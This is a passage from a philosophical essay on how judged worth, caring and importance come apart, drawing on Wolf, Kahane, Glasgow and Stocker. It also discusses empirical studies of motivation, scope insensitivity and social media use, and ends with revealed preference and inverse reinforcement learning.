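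If Wolf is right, a scholar who spends ten years on a catalogue of Dou's work need not believe that anyone would have been worse off without it. She can care about the paintings because they are excellent. The dermatologist's case doesn't depend on Wolf's view, since even someone who thinks all value depends on benefit can agree that the dermatologist does a great deal of good and is replaceable.

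### A vocation admired and declined

Suppose a piano tuner admires hospice nurses. She thinks they do some of the most valuable work there is, and that their patients would suffer terribly without them. She would be good at nursing, but she has never wanted to do it. Her twin sister, who has the same abilities and the same opinion of nursing, becomes a nurse. Nursing is as valuable and makes as much difference in both cases, but it has no place in the tuner's life.

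This is a better example for Frankfurt's purposes than his ice cream cone, because we can't explain the tuner's lack of interest by saying that nursing is a small good. But we probably find her choice acceptable partly because we assume that other people will become nurses. If the hospice would have to close unless she worked there, her refusal would be much harder to defend. Similarly, Wolf thinks that medical students who want to make the world a better place have reason to consider the specialties that are short of doctors.

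Even then, the tuner would not necessarily come to feel a vocation. She might take the job out of duty, do it well, and miss her pianos. The hospice could also be important to her without her wanting to work there, for example if her father were dying in it.

### When caring goes beyond worth

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems. Rawls considered whether the man might be neurotic and count grass to avoid other people. But he concluded that if it is really the man's nature to enjoy this and nothing else, and there is no way to change him, then counting grass is good for him and a rational plan for his life would centre on it.

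Other philosophers treat counting grass as a typical way to waste one's life. The two verdicts may be compatible, because counting grass could be the best life available to this man and still waste his abilities. The activity also probably isn't entirely worthless. An accurate count of a large lawn would be extremely difficult, so it might be a minor achievement by Hurka's standards. An example of something with no worth should be easy as well as pointless.

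In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Wolf holds that a life is meaningful when a person is attracted to something worthy of that attraction and can do something about it. A life spent gazing at a goldfish would therefore not be meaningful, however fulfilling it was. Arpaly replies that no normal adult would find such a life fulfilling. She argues that people who say their pets fulfil them usually either overestimate how much the animals understand or have such limited capacities that caring for a pet is as much as they can manage, in which case it may really fulfil them. Haidt adds that philosophers who judge what is worthwhile may wrongly dismiss pursuits such as breeding horses.

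If Arpaly is right, we may react badly to the goldfish example because we suspect something is wrong with the person, not because goldfish are unworthy of devotion. *The Ordinary Meaningful Life* (Glasgow 2022) gives a more realistic example. A hedge fund manager retires at fifty with a fortune and realises he has lost his partner, his children and his friends in pursuing it. He got what he wanted and now thinks it was the wrong thing to want. Arpaly could say he misjudged what would fulfil him. But if he enjoyed every year of his career, he may still believe he gave too much of himself to money.

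Strong concern for something minor isn't always a mistake. Wolf describes staying up all night to sew her daughter's butterfly costume so that the wings will stand out at a good angle in the next day's parade. She does it out of love, and does not think that morality or her own interest requires it. The angle has almost no value, and we would be baffled if she went to the same trouble for a shop-window dummy.

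### Impact and importance

On one account, a thing is important if it has large effects. In *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*, Kahane tests this by imagining a device that lets us change the orbits of planets in distant galaxies where there is no life and never could be. Using it would have enormous effects but would make nothing better or worse. Kahane thinks the device might amuse us but would not make us important.

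He concludes that the difference must be a difference to value. On his account, a thing's importance within a domain depends on how much it changes the domain's overall intrinsic value, compared with the other things in it. Large effects usually matter because they change the value of more things. The mayor of New York is more important than the governor of Alaska, although Alaska covers far more land.

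The philosopher Robert Nozick held that an important event must have effects and that these must make a large difference to value. Kahane replies that importance doesn't require effects at all. If a pleasant life ends in a short period of terrible suffering, the suffering is extremely important in that life, although it can't affect anything that came before. His other example is Franz Kafka, who asked his friend Max Brod to destroy his manuscripts. If Brod had obeyed, Kafka would have influenced nobody, but Kahane thinks Kafka would still have been an important writer. This example is less convincing than the first, because a burned novel that nobody ever read may have little value.

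In Kahane's account, a thing's importance depends on what we compare it with. Suppose that a walk is worth 5 units of value. It accounts for half the value in a day that contains 10 units, but only five billionths of the value in a world that contains a billion. The walk is equally good in both cases. If nothing else had value, it would be the most important thing in the universe. Kahane uses this reasoning to argue that humanity may be important on a cosmic scale if we are alone.

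We can't always calculate importance as a share of total value. If a day contains 5 units of good and 5 of bad, its total value is zero, and the walk's value cannot be a fraction of that. In *Importance, Fame, And Death*, Kahane acknowledges a related problem about Napoleon, who was obviously important although his good and bad effects might roughly cancel out. We can also measure the difference a thing makes either by how much value it actually brings about or by how much would have been missing without it, and Kahane allows both measures. The dermatologist is important to her patients' health by the first measure but makes no difference to it by the second.

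Kahane holds that things deserve attention in proportion to their importance. If we always compared things with everything else in the world, the woman with 100 units of concern would again have almost none left for her choir. But Kahane treats importance as relative to a domain and to the people concerned with it, so the woman can give the choir much of her attention when planning her week and none when deciding how to vote. His account doesn't settle how much she should think about her week and how much about the world. He also says he can justifiably ignore events that are immensely important in Moldovan history, so something can be very important without everyone having to care about it.

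### Whether it is good to be important

The baseball player Ted Williams wanted people to say, truthfully, that he was the greatest hitter who ever lived. The painter Frida Kahlo said she despised the ambition to become somebody. Many philosophers side with Williams at least in thinking that important achievements make a life more meaningful. Glasgow disagrees. He thinks a pursuit must have some objective value to add meaning to a life, but above that minimum, only the person's engagement with it affects how much meaning it adds. He sets the minimum low enough to include raising a child or writing a song.

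In Glasgow's main example, a trickster offers you a choice on your twenty-fifth birthday. You can teach in a primary school, raise children and grow old among your childhood friends, as you have always wanted. Or you can cure cancer, which nobody else can do, but you will have no family and will spend your life on laboratory work and budgets that you find unbearably tedious. Glasgow thinks you ought to cure cancer, but that your life would have less meaning, even supposing you would be fairly happy. He also describes a historian who could write a book on tyranny that might help protect democracy. The subject bores the historian, who would rather write about a forgotten revolution in the textile industry because his grandparents worked in the garment trade and told him stories about it. Glasgow thinks the book on textiles would be more meaningful for the historian.

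In both examples, the less important pursuit is also the more engaging one, so they show at most that greater engagement can make up for less importance. Glasgow recognises this and looks for cases in which only the importance changes. A man who unclogs septic systems and feels nothing for the work might move from a gated community of holiday homes to a poor city in a sanitation crisis. His work would become far more important but, according to Glasgow, no more meaningful to him. Similarly, a woman who runs a world-changing charity but longs to be at home may find her life just as empty as a mother at home who longs to work for the charity.

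But these people are poor test cases because they have no engagement with what they are doing. Suppose that, contrary to Glasgow's view, the meaning of a pursuit is its value multiplied by the person's engagement. If the value of the septic work rises from 10 to 1,000 while the man's engagement stays at 0, its meaning is 0 both times, so Glasgow's theory and its rival give the same answer. To decide between them, we need two people who are equally absorbed in work of unequal value. Glasgow does compare a famous artist with an equally devoted minor one, and he judges their lives equally meaningful. Many people would agree, but this is a direct judgement about the point in dispute, and he accepts that some readers will judge differently.

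Kahane distinguishes importance from meaning. Someone who bravely overcomes hardship and raises a flourishing family has a meaningful and admirable life, but the world would be much the same without it. Kahane also argues that importance can be good for a person in its own right. He imagines a Cold War spy who plays a decisive part in history that nobody will ever know about. She wants her side to win, but she may also want to be the one who makes the difference. Kahane thinks this second desire reflects a wish for one's existence to matter.

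Kahane does not recommend every kind of importance. A laboratory technician who started a deadly epidemic through laziness would be extremely important, but not enviable. A scientist looking for a cure should want above all that someone finds it. She may also want, less strongly, to find it herself, but it would be vicious to want nobody to find it if she doesn't.

The spy example shows that people can want importance for its own sake, but not that they are better off for having it. Kahane explains what the desire is about, but Kahlo could still say it is foolish. In *Article Spotlight*, Glasgow says he is working on a broader case for being merely ordinary, which covers goods such as achievement and flourishing as well as meaning. Wanting to be important also differs from caring about important things. The scientist who would prefer no cure to a rival's cure wants to be important but cares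 very little about important things.

### Is importance only the amount of value?

Some of Kahane's examples are harder to explain than the crossword if "important" just means "very valuable". Calling a crossword unimportant could mean only that it isn't very good. But a slip of the tongue that ends a career may have much less intrinsic value or disvalue than a headache, and yet be far more important.

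One can reply that we should include the value of a thing's effects. The dermatologist then produces a great deal of value, but in a sense it still makes no difference whether she or someone else does the job. One can reply again that we should count only value that would otherwise have been missing. Kahane also mentions a disfiguring skin condition, which is a major event in a person's life but seems much less important when a catastrophic plague breaks out, even though the condition is as bad as before. To explain this, one has to say that importance depends on how an amount of value compares with other amounts.

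Importance still depends on amounts of value, but it is no longer itself an amount. Similarly, a child's being tall for her age is not a height, although it depends entirely on people's heights.

The piano tuner and her sister are a more serious problem. Nursing has the same value, the same effects and the same rivals for both women, but only the sister finds it important as a vocation. In many real cases nursing would also be better *for* the sister, but suppose that each woman would have flourished equally in either job. They would then still differ in what they care about, and we could not discover this by measuring value, however carefully. A philosopher who thinks that importance must be independent of caring may refuse to call this a difference in importance, but he must still recognise that the women differ.

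In the table, "difference made" means the difference to how well things go, compared with what would otherwise have happened.

| Case | Worth | Amount of value | Difference made | Does strong caring make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A crossword | Good for its own sake | Small | Small | As a hobby, yes; as the centre of a life, doubtful |
| Saving a bishop at chess | None apart from the game | None | None outside the game | As a strong desire while the game lasts |
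| The butterfly costume | A minor good | Small | Small | Yes, out of love for the daughter |
| Dou's paintings | Good for their own sake | Large | Perhaps none to anyone's welfare; fewer excellent paintings | Yes |
| The dermatologist's work | Good for what it does for patients | Large | None, if another doctor would have treated them | Yes |
| Hospice nursing, for the piano tuner | Good for what it does for patients | Large | Large if nurses are scarce | Yes, but she may decline while others will do it |
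| Counting grass | Doubtful | Very small at most | Little beyond the man's own pleasure | Yes for Rawls, if the man can enjoy nothing else; no for those who think it a waste |
| Moving lifeless planets | None | None | None, despite vast physical effects | No |
| Curing cancer, for someone who hates laboratory work | Good for the suffering it prevents | Enormous | Enormous | Yes, though the work may never engage her |

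## Experiments and field studies of the gap between judged worth and motivation

The piano tuner thought highly of nursing but never wanted to be a nurse. In *Desiring the Bad* (1979), the philosopher Michael Stocker considers people who once wanted the good thing. One of his examples is a man who, when young, cared about suffering everywhere and worked to relieve it. Now he looks after only his family and friends. He remembers his earlier life and knows how much he could still do for strangers, but he has lost the desire to do it.

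Stocker thinks this is common. People who are exhausted, ill or in despair may stop pursuing what they believe to be good without thinking any less of it. Someone with depression may even suffer more because she sees clearly all the good she could be doing. Stocker also describes people who are drawn to what they think is bad. A jealous man whose partner has left him may want to hurt her for its own sake, without supposing that any good will come of it.

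Stocker attacks the view that we want things, or act intentionally, only "under the guise of the good", meaning that we see some value in whatever we pursue. Velleman questions this view of action in *The Guise of the Good* (1992) and complains that the agent it describes is "a square". A defender can answer that a desire makes its object *seem* good even to someone who judges it bad, just as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. That may explain the jealous man. But a defender who gives this answer concedes that how attractive a thing seems can differ from how good we judge it to be, and the example of the man who has stopped helping strangers requires only that difference.

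Stocker does not think such cases are harmless. In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories* (1976), he had already argued that it is desirable for people to value what moves them and to be moved by what they value.

Many readers will recognise Stocker's cases from their own lives, but we can't infer from that how common they are or how wide the gap is. To find out, we would need to measure both how good a person thinks something is and how strongly it moves her. Few studies do both. Most measure a related quantity, and these quantities are easy to confuse. Suppose a man is eating crisps in front of the television. We could ask how much he enjoys them, whether he thinks eating them is worthwhile, what he would pay for another packet, how far he would walk to get one, or how much of the evening he spends eating. The five answers might disagree, and none of them is the intrinsic value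 of eating crisps.

### "Wanting" and "liking" in rats

The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish the pull of a reward from the pleasure of getting it. They call the pull "wanting", and *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* explains that the quotation marks distinguish it from wanting in the everyday sense. "Wanting" can be unconscious and need not involve a goal, so it is even further from Frankfurt's caring than an ordinary desire is.

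Researchers measure "liking" by watching for the characteristic mouth movements that rats and human infants make when they taste something sweet. *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that these movements occur even in rats and infants that lack a functioning forebrain, so they are at best a sign of a simple, automatic reaction to sweetness and do not show that the animal has formed an opinion of the food.

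Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, tested whether a drug could increase the pull of sugar without making it more pleasant. The experiment had four stages:

1. Rats learned to press one of two levers to get sugar pellets.
2. In separate sessions, a light came on for thirty seconds and the rats received free pellets. They did not have to press anything, so they learned only that the light went with sugar.
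3. The researchers injected amphetamine, which raises levels of the brain chemical dopamine, into a region called the nucleus accumbens. On other days they injected a liquid without the drug. They then let the rats press the levers, but no sugar came. From time to time the light came on, whatever the rats were doing.
4. In a different test, the researchers put sugar solution into rats' mouths and counted the facial reactions, again with and without the drug.

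The light made the rats press the sugar lever more, and amphetamine made this effect much stronger. Pressing produced neither sugar nor light, so a better taste could not explain the extra pressing. In the tasting test, doses that increased pressing did not increase the rats' reactions to sugar.

*Food reward in the obese and after weight loss* reports that morphine injected into the same brain region does increase these reactions, so it seems the rats were not already showing as much pleasure as rats can show. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009) describes an experiment in which rats learned that a first signal predicted a second signal, which predicted sugar. The first signal gave the most information about what was coming, while the second came closest to the reward and had the strongest pull. Amphetamine increased the brain activity associated with pull, without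 a similar increase in the activity associated with prediction or with pleasure. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015), a review, concludes that changing dopamine does not reliably change "liking" in animals or humans, although it does change how hard animals will work for food.

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, calls the separation of wanting from liking only "apparent". Rolls holds that a reward that genes or learning have set as a goal explains both why an animal works for it and how the animal feels on getting it. In his account, "wanting" refers to a learned tendency to approach things associated with reward. If he is right, Wyvell and Berridge have shown that how strongly a light attracts rats need not match how much they enjoy sugar, but it would be misleading to say that the rats pursued a goal they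 did not enjoy.

The rats are not examples of what Stocker described, because his characters judge that something is good and the experiment didn't test whether the rats made any such judgement. The experiment does count against inferring how pleasant a thing is from how eagerly an animal pursues it. If a thing can attract an animal more strongly without giving it more pleasure, then even a hedonist shouldn't use eagerness as a measure of value.

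### Effort and depression

Stocker himself mentions depression. Psychologists have long used "anhedonia" for a loss of interest or pleasure, so the term covers two things that the rat experiments separate. A depressed person might not enjoy a film, or she might enjoy it well enough once it started but be unable to get herself to the cinema.

Treadway and colleagues (2009), in *Worth the "EEfRT"?*, introduced a task that measures willingness to work. In each round, a participant chooses between an easy job and a hard one. The easy job is to press a button 30 times in 7 seconds with the index finger, for a chance of winning one dollar. The hard job is to press it 100 times in 21 seconds with the little finger of the weaker hand, for a chance of winning up to about four dollars. The size of the larger prize and the odds of winning vary from round to round. In *Effort-Based Decision-Making in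 Major Depressive Disorder*, Treadway and colleagues (2012) gave the task to people with major depression. The patients were less willing than people without depression to choose the hard job, and their choices depended less on how large or likely the prize was.

The patients might have scored low because they cared less about the money, found the button-pressing more tiring, or expected to fail. The task measures how people weigh reward against effort, so we cannot tell from a low score which of the two has changed. The score also does not measure how much the patients thought the money was worth.

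Sherdell, Waugh and Gotlib (2012), in *Anticipatory Pleasure Predicts Motivation for Reward in Major Depression*, also measured enjoyment. They asked 38 depressed people and 30 people who had never had a psychiatric disorder to rate how much they liked humorous and unfunny cartoons. The participants then repeatedly chose which type to see next, knowing how much effort they would have to make first. The two groups liked the cartoons about equally. Among the people without depression, those who liked the cartoons more were willing to work harder for them. Among the depressed participants, liking did not predict effort, but how little pleasure they generally looked forward to did.

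The depressed participants' enjoyment was apparently intact, but it had lost its usual connection with how much effort they were willing to make. They resemble the woman who would enjoy the film but cannot get to the cinema. However, the samples were small, so the correlation may have appeared in one group and not the other partly by chance. The study also compared effort with liking, while Stocker's claim is about effort and judged goodness, and hardly anyone thinks it matters much whether they see another cartoon. A closer test would measure how much effort depressed people make to do things they say are worthwhile, such as answering a friend's letter.

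### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The experiments on effort vary what a person has to do for a reward. Other studies vary the amount of good at stake and test whether people respond. Most of us would say that saving 200,000 birds is much better than saving 2,000. If people are moved by how much good they think something does, they should presumably be willing to give more to save the larger number.

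Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) surveyed shoppers at two malls in Georgia for *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*. Contingent valuation estimates what something is worth to people by asking what they would pay for it. The respondents read about ponds of waste oil in the American Southwest where migrating waterfowl landed and died. The government could require the owners to cover the ponds with wire netting, which would raise the price of oil and most other goods. The researchers asked respondents the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, to prevent the deaths. They randomly assigned each person to read that the netting would save about 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds a year. The shoppers completed 1,205 questionnaires, and the main figures are based on 855 of them.

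| Birds saved each year | Answers | Average offer | Median offer | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 288 | $80 | $25 | $187 |
| 20,000 | 286 | $78 | $25 | $132 |
| 200,000 | 281 | $88 | $25 | $166 |

The average offer comes to four cents a bird in the first group and less than a twentieth of a cent in the third. None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. William Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass this simple test and was surprised by the result.

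Individual answers varied so widely that the averages are not very precise. The figures in the table give a rough 95 per cent range for the difference between the largest and smallest groups, from 21 dollars less to 37 dollars more, so a moderate increase is possible. But if offers had risen in proportion to the number of birds, the third group would have offered about 8,000 dollars a year.

We should not have expected that, because few households can spend 8,000 dollars a year on ducks, and someone who would pay 80 dollars to save 2,000 birds may reasonably want to spend her next 80 dollars on something else. But limited income does not explain why the typical offer stayed at 25 dollars, since many people who could afford 25 dollars could also have afforded 30.

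The survey's wording may partly explain the result. Desvousges and colleagues told respondents that the birds that died in the ponds made up "much less than 1 percent" of the region's 8.5 million waterfowl in the first version, "less than 1 percent" in the second and "about 2 percent" in the third. Someone who values a thriving population more than each individual bird could sensibly regard all three losses as small. Her indifference to the number of birds would then reflect what she thinks is valuable, and her offer would match her judgement.

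Some respondents may also have been guessing what the programme would cost instead of considering what it was worth to them. The researchers found many people doing this when they tried out early drafts of the survey, and they changed the wording to prevent it. If some respondents still did this, we should expect similar answers, because netting for a pond costs the same however many birds would have landed there.

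Exxon paid for the research after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil in Alaska in 1989. The company faced claims for damage to nature that might be based on such surveys, so it stood to gain if the surveys looked unreliable. Kevin Boyle, one of the researchers, says in a foreword to the 2010 edition that Exxon put no pressure on them. But he thinks the design has a fundamental difficulty. Each shopper saw only one number, whereas people buying things usually see the alternatives side by side. A shopper who sees only the figure of 2,000 birds can't judge whether that is a lot.

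Later evidence on this is mixed. Boyle cites work by Foster and Mourato in which people choosing among alternatives responded more to amounts than people answering a survey like the one about the birds did. *Testing for Robustness of Dichotomous Choice Contingent Valuation Willingness to Pay Estimates*, a dissertation on endangered American fish and wildlife, found that separate groups offered more for a larger set of species than for part of it, but people who answered both questions did not. So we can't conclude that people always ignore amounts, or that seeing both amounts always makes them respond to the difference.

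The shoppers also didn't have to pay. Boyle describes a review of 28 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they paid when the money was real. The typical overstatement was 35 per cent. So an offer in a survey doesn't by itself measure how strongly a person is moved. It may not measure how good she thinks the result would be either, because nobody asked the shoppers that. Some of them may have offered 25 dollars simply to express support for wildlife, and that support can be the same whether 2,000 or 200,000 birds are dying.

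### One panda or four

Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, suggest that people's sensitivity to quantity depends on how they arrive at a valuation. When people go by feeling, they respond strongly to whether there is anything to value but hardly notice how much of it there is, so they would value several animals little more than one. When they calculate, their valuation rises more steadily with the number of animals.

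In one experiment, students said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. Some saw a picture of each panda, while others saw only a dot for each. With pictures, they offered a little over 19 dollars on average for one panda and slightly less for four. With dots, they offered about 12 dollars for one and, according to Li, Liu and Li (2019) in *Frozen by stress*, significantly more for four.

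The pictures thus raised the offer for a single panda and removed the effect of adding three more. A natural explanation is that the first picture had already moved students about as much as a picture of a panda can. It seems unlikely that they thought the extra pandas worthless. But each student saw either one panda or four, and none was asked to choose between saving one and saving four. A student might feel equally moved in the two cases and still choose to save all four. Brentano would find no fault with that student, because he thought that what matters is whether we prefer the better thing.

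The evidence for the general theory is modest. Feldman and Tam (2021) repeated a different experiment from the same article, which compared receiving music books with receiving cash. It is the only attempt to repeat part of the research listed in *Music, Pandas, and Muggers*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, which classes the outcome as mixed. Feldman and Tam found that the monetary value of the reward made less difference to people when the reward was music books, but the effect was small. It accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in responses, compared with 2 per cent in the original.

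Some psychologists have claimed that larger numbers of victims can even reduce concern. In one study in *Compassion Fade* (2014), 208 Swedish students read about a seven-year-old girl called Rokia, a nine-year-old boy called Moussa, or both, and said how much of a hypothetical 70 crowns they would give to protect them from hunger. The article argues that sympathy and donations are greatest for a single child. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* (2018) reports two studies in which the number of victims made no detectable difference to people's feelings or to their willingness to help. The second study used donations from a possible lottery prize and was not an exact replication of earlier work, so it doesn't refute the earlier findings. Even if concern never falls as numbers rise, these results count against the view that it grows in proportion to the amount of good at stake.

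The same amounts may also matter more to some people than to others. Li and colleagues asked 248 Americans online the most they would pay for five Beatles CDs and for ten. People with low stress offered about $48 for five and $59 for ten. People with high stress offered about $56 and $58, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers measured stress but did not induce it, so something else may explain why the second group's offers rose less. Most people also have little use for a tenth Beatles album, so these figures don't show which group responded appropriately.

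### Time on the phone

All these surveys and laboratory tasks ask people to respond to situations a researcher has set up. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) studied social media use, which already took up hours of people's day. The three economists wanted to know how much of that time people would rather not spend. In 2020 they ran an experiment with roughly 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64, using an app that recorded how long participants spent on their phones.

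The experiment had two parts. In one, the researchers paid some participants for three weeks to use social media and a few similar apps less. They cut their use by nearly an hour a day, and after the payments stopped they still used the apps somewhat less than the other participants. That suggests their use had been partly a habit, which the payments weakened. In the other part, some participants could set themselves optional daily time limits, but weren't paid to do so. Over twelve weeks, people with access to the limits used the apps about 22 minutes a day less than people without it, a reduction of 16 per cent.

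Someone who uses her phone exactly as much as she wants to has no reason to set a limit that stops her. Many people do set one, which is good evidence that they expected to be motivated later in the day to use their phones more than they wanted to when they set the limit. This is better evidence than complaints about screen time, because people can complain without restricting their phone use.

The economists estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or about 37 minutes a day for a person who spends two hours on it. This figure comes from a model they fitted to the results of the experiment, and it is nearly twice as large as the effect of the limits. One reason for the difference is that participants were partly unaware of their own self-control problems, so some who would have benefited from a strict limit did not set one. Another is that using the apps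 today makes people want to use them more tomorrow, and participants paid little attention to this when they decided how long to spend. If the model misrepresents either of these, the true share could be higher or lower.

A policy brief also called *Digital addiction*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), reports results from the same 2020 experiment, so it adds no independent confirmation. Brookings, which published the brief, gives the result as about one-third. The share might be different for other people or in other years, because the participants had volunteered to let researchers monitor their phones, and the experiment took place in the first year of the pandemic, when many people had little else to do in the evenings.

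The phrase "self-control problems" also contains a philosophical assumption. Suppose a woman decides at breakfast to spend no more than half an hour on Instagram, then spends an hour and a half there in the evening. The model treats the breakfast decision as what she really prefers and the extra hour as a failure. That is often right. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, participants in the experiment reported being less likely to lose sleep or to use their phones to put off work. But perhaps the woman spent the extra hour comforting a friend whose father had died, and at breakfast she had underestimated how valuable being reachable might be. The experiment can establish that her evening conflicted with her plan, but not which of the two was wiser.

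Someone who limits her time on Instagram may believe that an hour of chatting with friends there is good for its own sake, but think that sleep is better. Her limit is evidence of how she prefers to divide her time when she isn't immediately tempted, rather than of what she thinks of Instagram itself. That preference is nearer to judged worth than the time she actually spends. It also resembles caring in Frankfurt's sense, since she has taken steps to control which of her desires she acts on.

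### What Twitter users saw and what they said they wanted

Social media companies have usually decided what to show people by predicting engagement, such as clicks, likes and replies. These predictions depend heavily on what people have done before, so they reflect what moves users to respond, which is not necessarily what users are glad to have seen.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared judged worth and motivation on Twitter (now X). They published their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out only the striking results. For each of about 800 users, they collected tweets that Twitter's ranking had selected for that user and the latest tweets from the accounts the user followed. The users then rated how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

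The ranking favoured emotional tweets and tweets hostile to the other political side. About 62 per cent of the political tweets it selected expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of those in the chronological feed. Users said that such tweets made them feel worse about their political opponents. They slightly preferred the ranking's selection overall but did not prefer the political tweets it chose, so the ranking conflicted with what they said they wanted mainly over politics.

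The audit compared what the ranking selected with users' opinions, so it doesn't quite show that these users are a milder form of Stocker's jealous man, drawn to anger they disapprove of. The ranking relies on predictions about what a person will do, which can be wrong. A user may also reply to a hateful tweet because she thinks somebody should object. She has then acted on her judgement, and the ranking wrongly counts her reply as a sign that she wants to see more. Any system that infers what people value from what they choose has to deal with such mistakes.

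Milli and colleagues also examined what would happen if Twitter ranked tweets by what users say they want. Users would see less anger and less hostility towards the other side, but they might also see more tweets that agree with opinions they already hold. A user may be sincere in saying she wants such tweets, and she may endorse that preference more than her habit of clicking on insults. It could still be better for her to read some of the tweets she would rather not see.

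## Inferring what is valuable from what people do

Suppose a stranger watches how the baker spends her free evenings. She does crosswords on most evenings and goes to choir practice on some. The stranger wants to know what she thinks is good and what she cares about, but he can see only what she chooses. Economists have long faced this problem with shoppers. Computer scientists now face it too, because they want to build AI systems that act on people's values without anyone having to write them down.

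### Revealed preference

A revealed preference is a ranking of options that an observer infers from an agent's choices. The economist Paul Samuelson developed the idea in the 1930s and 1940s so that economists could study demand without speculating about buyers' minds. A shopper who takes pears when she could have had apples for the same money reveals that she prefers pears. If her choices are consistent enough, an economist can represent them with a utility function, which gives each option a number so that she always chooses the available option with the highest number. Her choices between gambles also show how far apart the numbers are. If she is indifferent between an apple for certain and a coin toss that gives her a pear or nothing, the number for an apple is halfway between the numbers for a pear and for nothing.

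Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that economists used one preference ranking to describe what a person chooses, what is in his interest and what he thinks ought to happen, although these often differ. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his remark that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, of which the person's own welfare is perhaps only one.

Sen illustrates this with two boys who find a large apple and a small one. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. When the first complains that this is unfair, the second asks which apple he would have taken. The first says the small one, and the second replies that the first has nothing to complain about, because that is the one he got. Sen points out that this would be a good answer if the first boy would have taken the small apple out of *sympathy*, because his friend's pleasure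 pleases him. His anger suggests that he would have acted from *commitment*, by which Sen means choosing something that one expects to be worse for oneself than another available option. Frankfurt uses "commitment" differently, for a commitment to go on wanting something. The first boy may have no lasting wish to be polite and just think that he ought to be.

Peacock, in *Introduction*, says that the example leaves much unexplained. The boy might be angry about his friend's rudeness rather than about the apple. Either way, an observer who saw the boy take the small apple and concluded that he likes small apples would be wrong.

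An economist can reply that the boy's options were really "taking the small apple politely" and "grabbing the large one", and that he preferred the first. The economist can then still rank the options by the boy's preferences, but a high rank no longer shows that an option is good for the boy. *Rational Choice Theory, Commitment, and Toward a Rational Basis for Quitting Smoking* attributes to Sen the stronger conclusion that commitment casts doubt on the whole project of representing behaviour as the maximisation of a person's utility. The weaker conclusion is already a problem for the stranger, because even from a complete record of the baker's choices he could learn only what moved her, all things considered.

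### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is easy to specify for chess, where a programmer can award 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, but much harder for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. In 2000 the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from a person's behaviour to the reward function that the behaviour would serve.

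The method takes a record of the situations a person faced and what she did in each, a description of how each possible action would change the situation, and usually a rate at which she discounts the future. It assumes that she acts, at least roughly, to obtain as much total reward as she can. It returns a reward function, which gives the reward of each action in each situation. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists had independently developed very similar mathematics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million trips from Google Maps to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved overall route quality by 16 to 24 per cent. Routes are a favourable case for the method because few people care about a road out of proportion to how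 good they think it is.

People do not always choose the same way in the same circumstances, so researchers need a rule that connects reward with the probability of a choice. The most common rule makes the probability of each option proportional to e raised to the power β*U*, where *U* is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she almost always takes the best. For two options the rule becomes

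ln(probability of B / probability of A) = β × (*U* of B − *U* of A)

The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing B. Machine-learning researchers often treat the randomness as error, while economists usually attribute it to things the person knows and the observer doesn't. For example, a driver who takes the slow road may have made a mistake, or she may have a parcel to collect there.

### The baker's evenings

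Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baker judges an evening of singing to have a value of 8, and that a "caring weight" of 0.25 represents how strongly this value moves her. The motivational pull of singing is then 8 × 0.25 = 2. She judges an evening of crosswords to have a value of 2, and its weight is 1.5, so its pull is 3. A single weight is a crude simplification of caring in Frankfurt's sense, but it is enough to show the difficulty.

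Suppose the log-odds of her choosing crosswords equal the difference in pull, which is 1. The odds are then e to 1, or about 2.72 to 1, so she chooses crosswords on about 73 per cent of her evenings. If the stranger assumes that pull measures value, he will conclude that she thinks crosswords are better than singing, even though she thinks singing is four times as good.

He can't correct this by watching longer. A thousand more evenings would fix the figure of 73 per cent more precisely, but many combinations of value and weight produce it:

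| Singing: value × weight = pull | Crosswords: value × weight = pull | What would be true of her |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 0.25 = 2 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | She thinks singing much better and cares more about crosswords |
| 2 × 1 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | She thinks crosswords better and cares in proportion |
| 5 × 0.4 = 2 | 5 × 0.6 = 3 | She thinks them equally good and cares more about crosswords |
| 9 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | She thinks singing splendid and doesn't care about it at all |

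The last row also shows that the choices do not determine the two pulls, since only the difference between them affects the odds. The choices also do not determine that difference unless we know β. If she chose less reliably, with a β of 0.5, the difference would have to be 2 to give the same odds.

The stranger's inference would be correct if the agent's weights were equal, as in the second row. Someone who infers value from pull therefore assumes that the agent cares about things in proportion to their value. Hurka thinks people should care in this way, but even he does not claim that they always do.

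### Inferring preferences and rationality together

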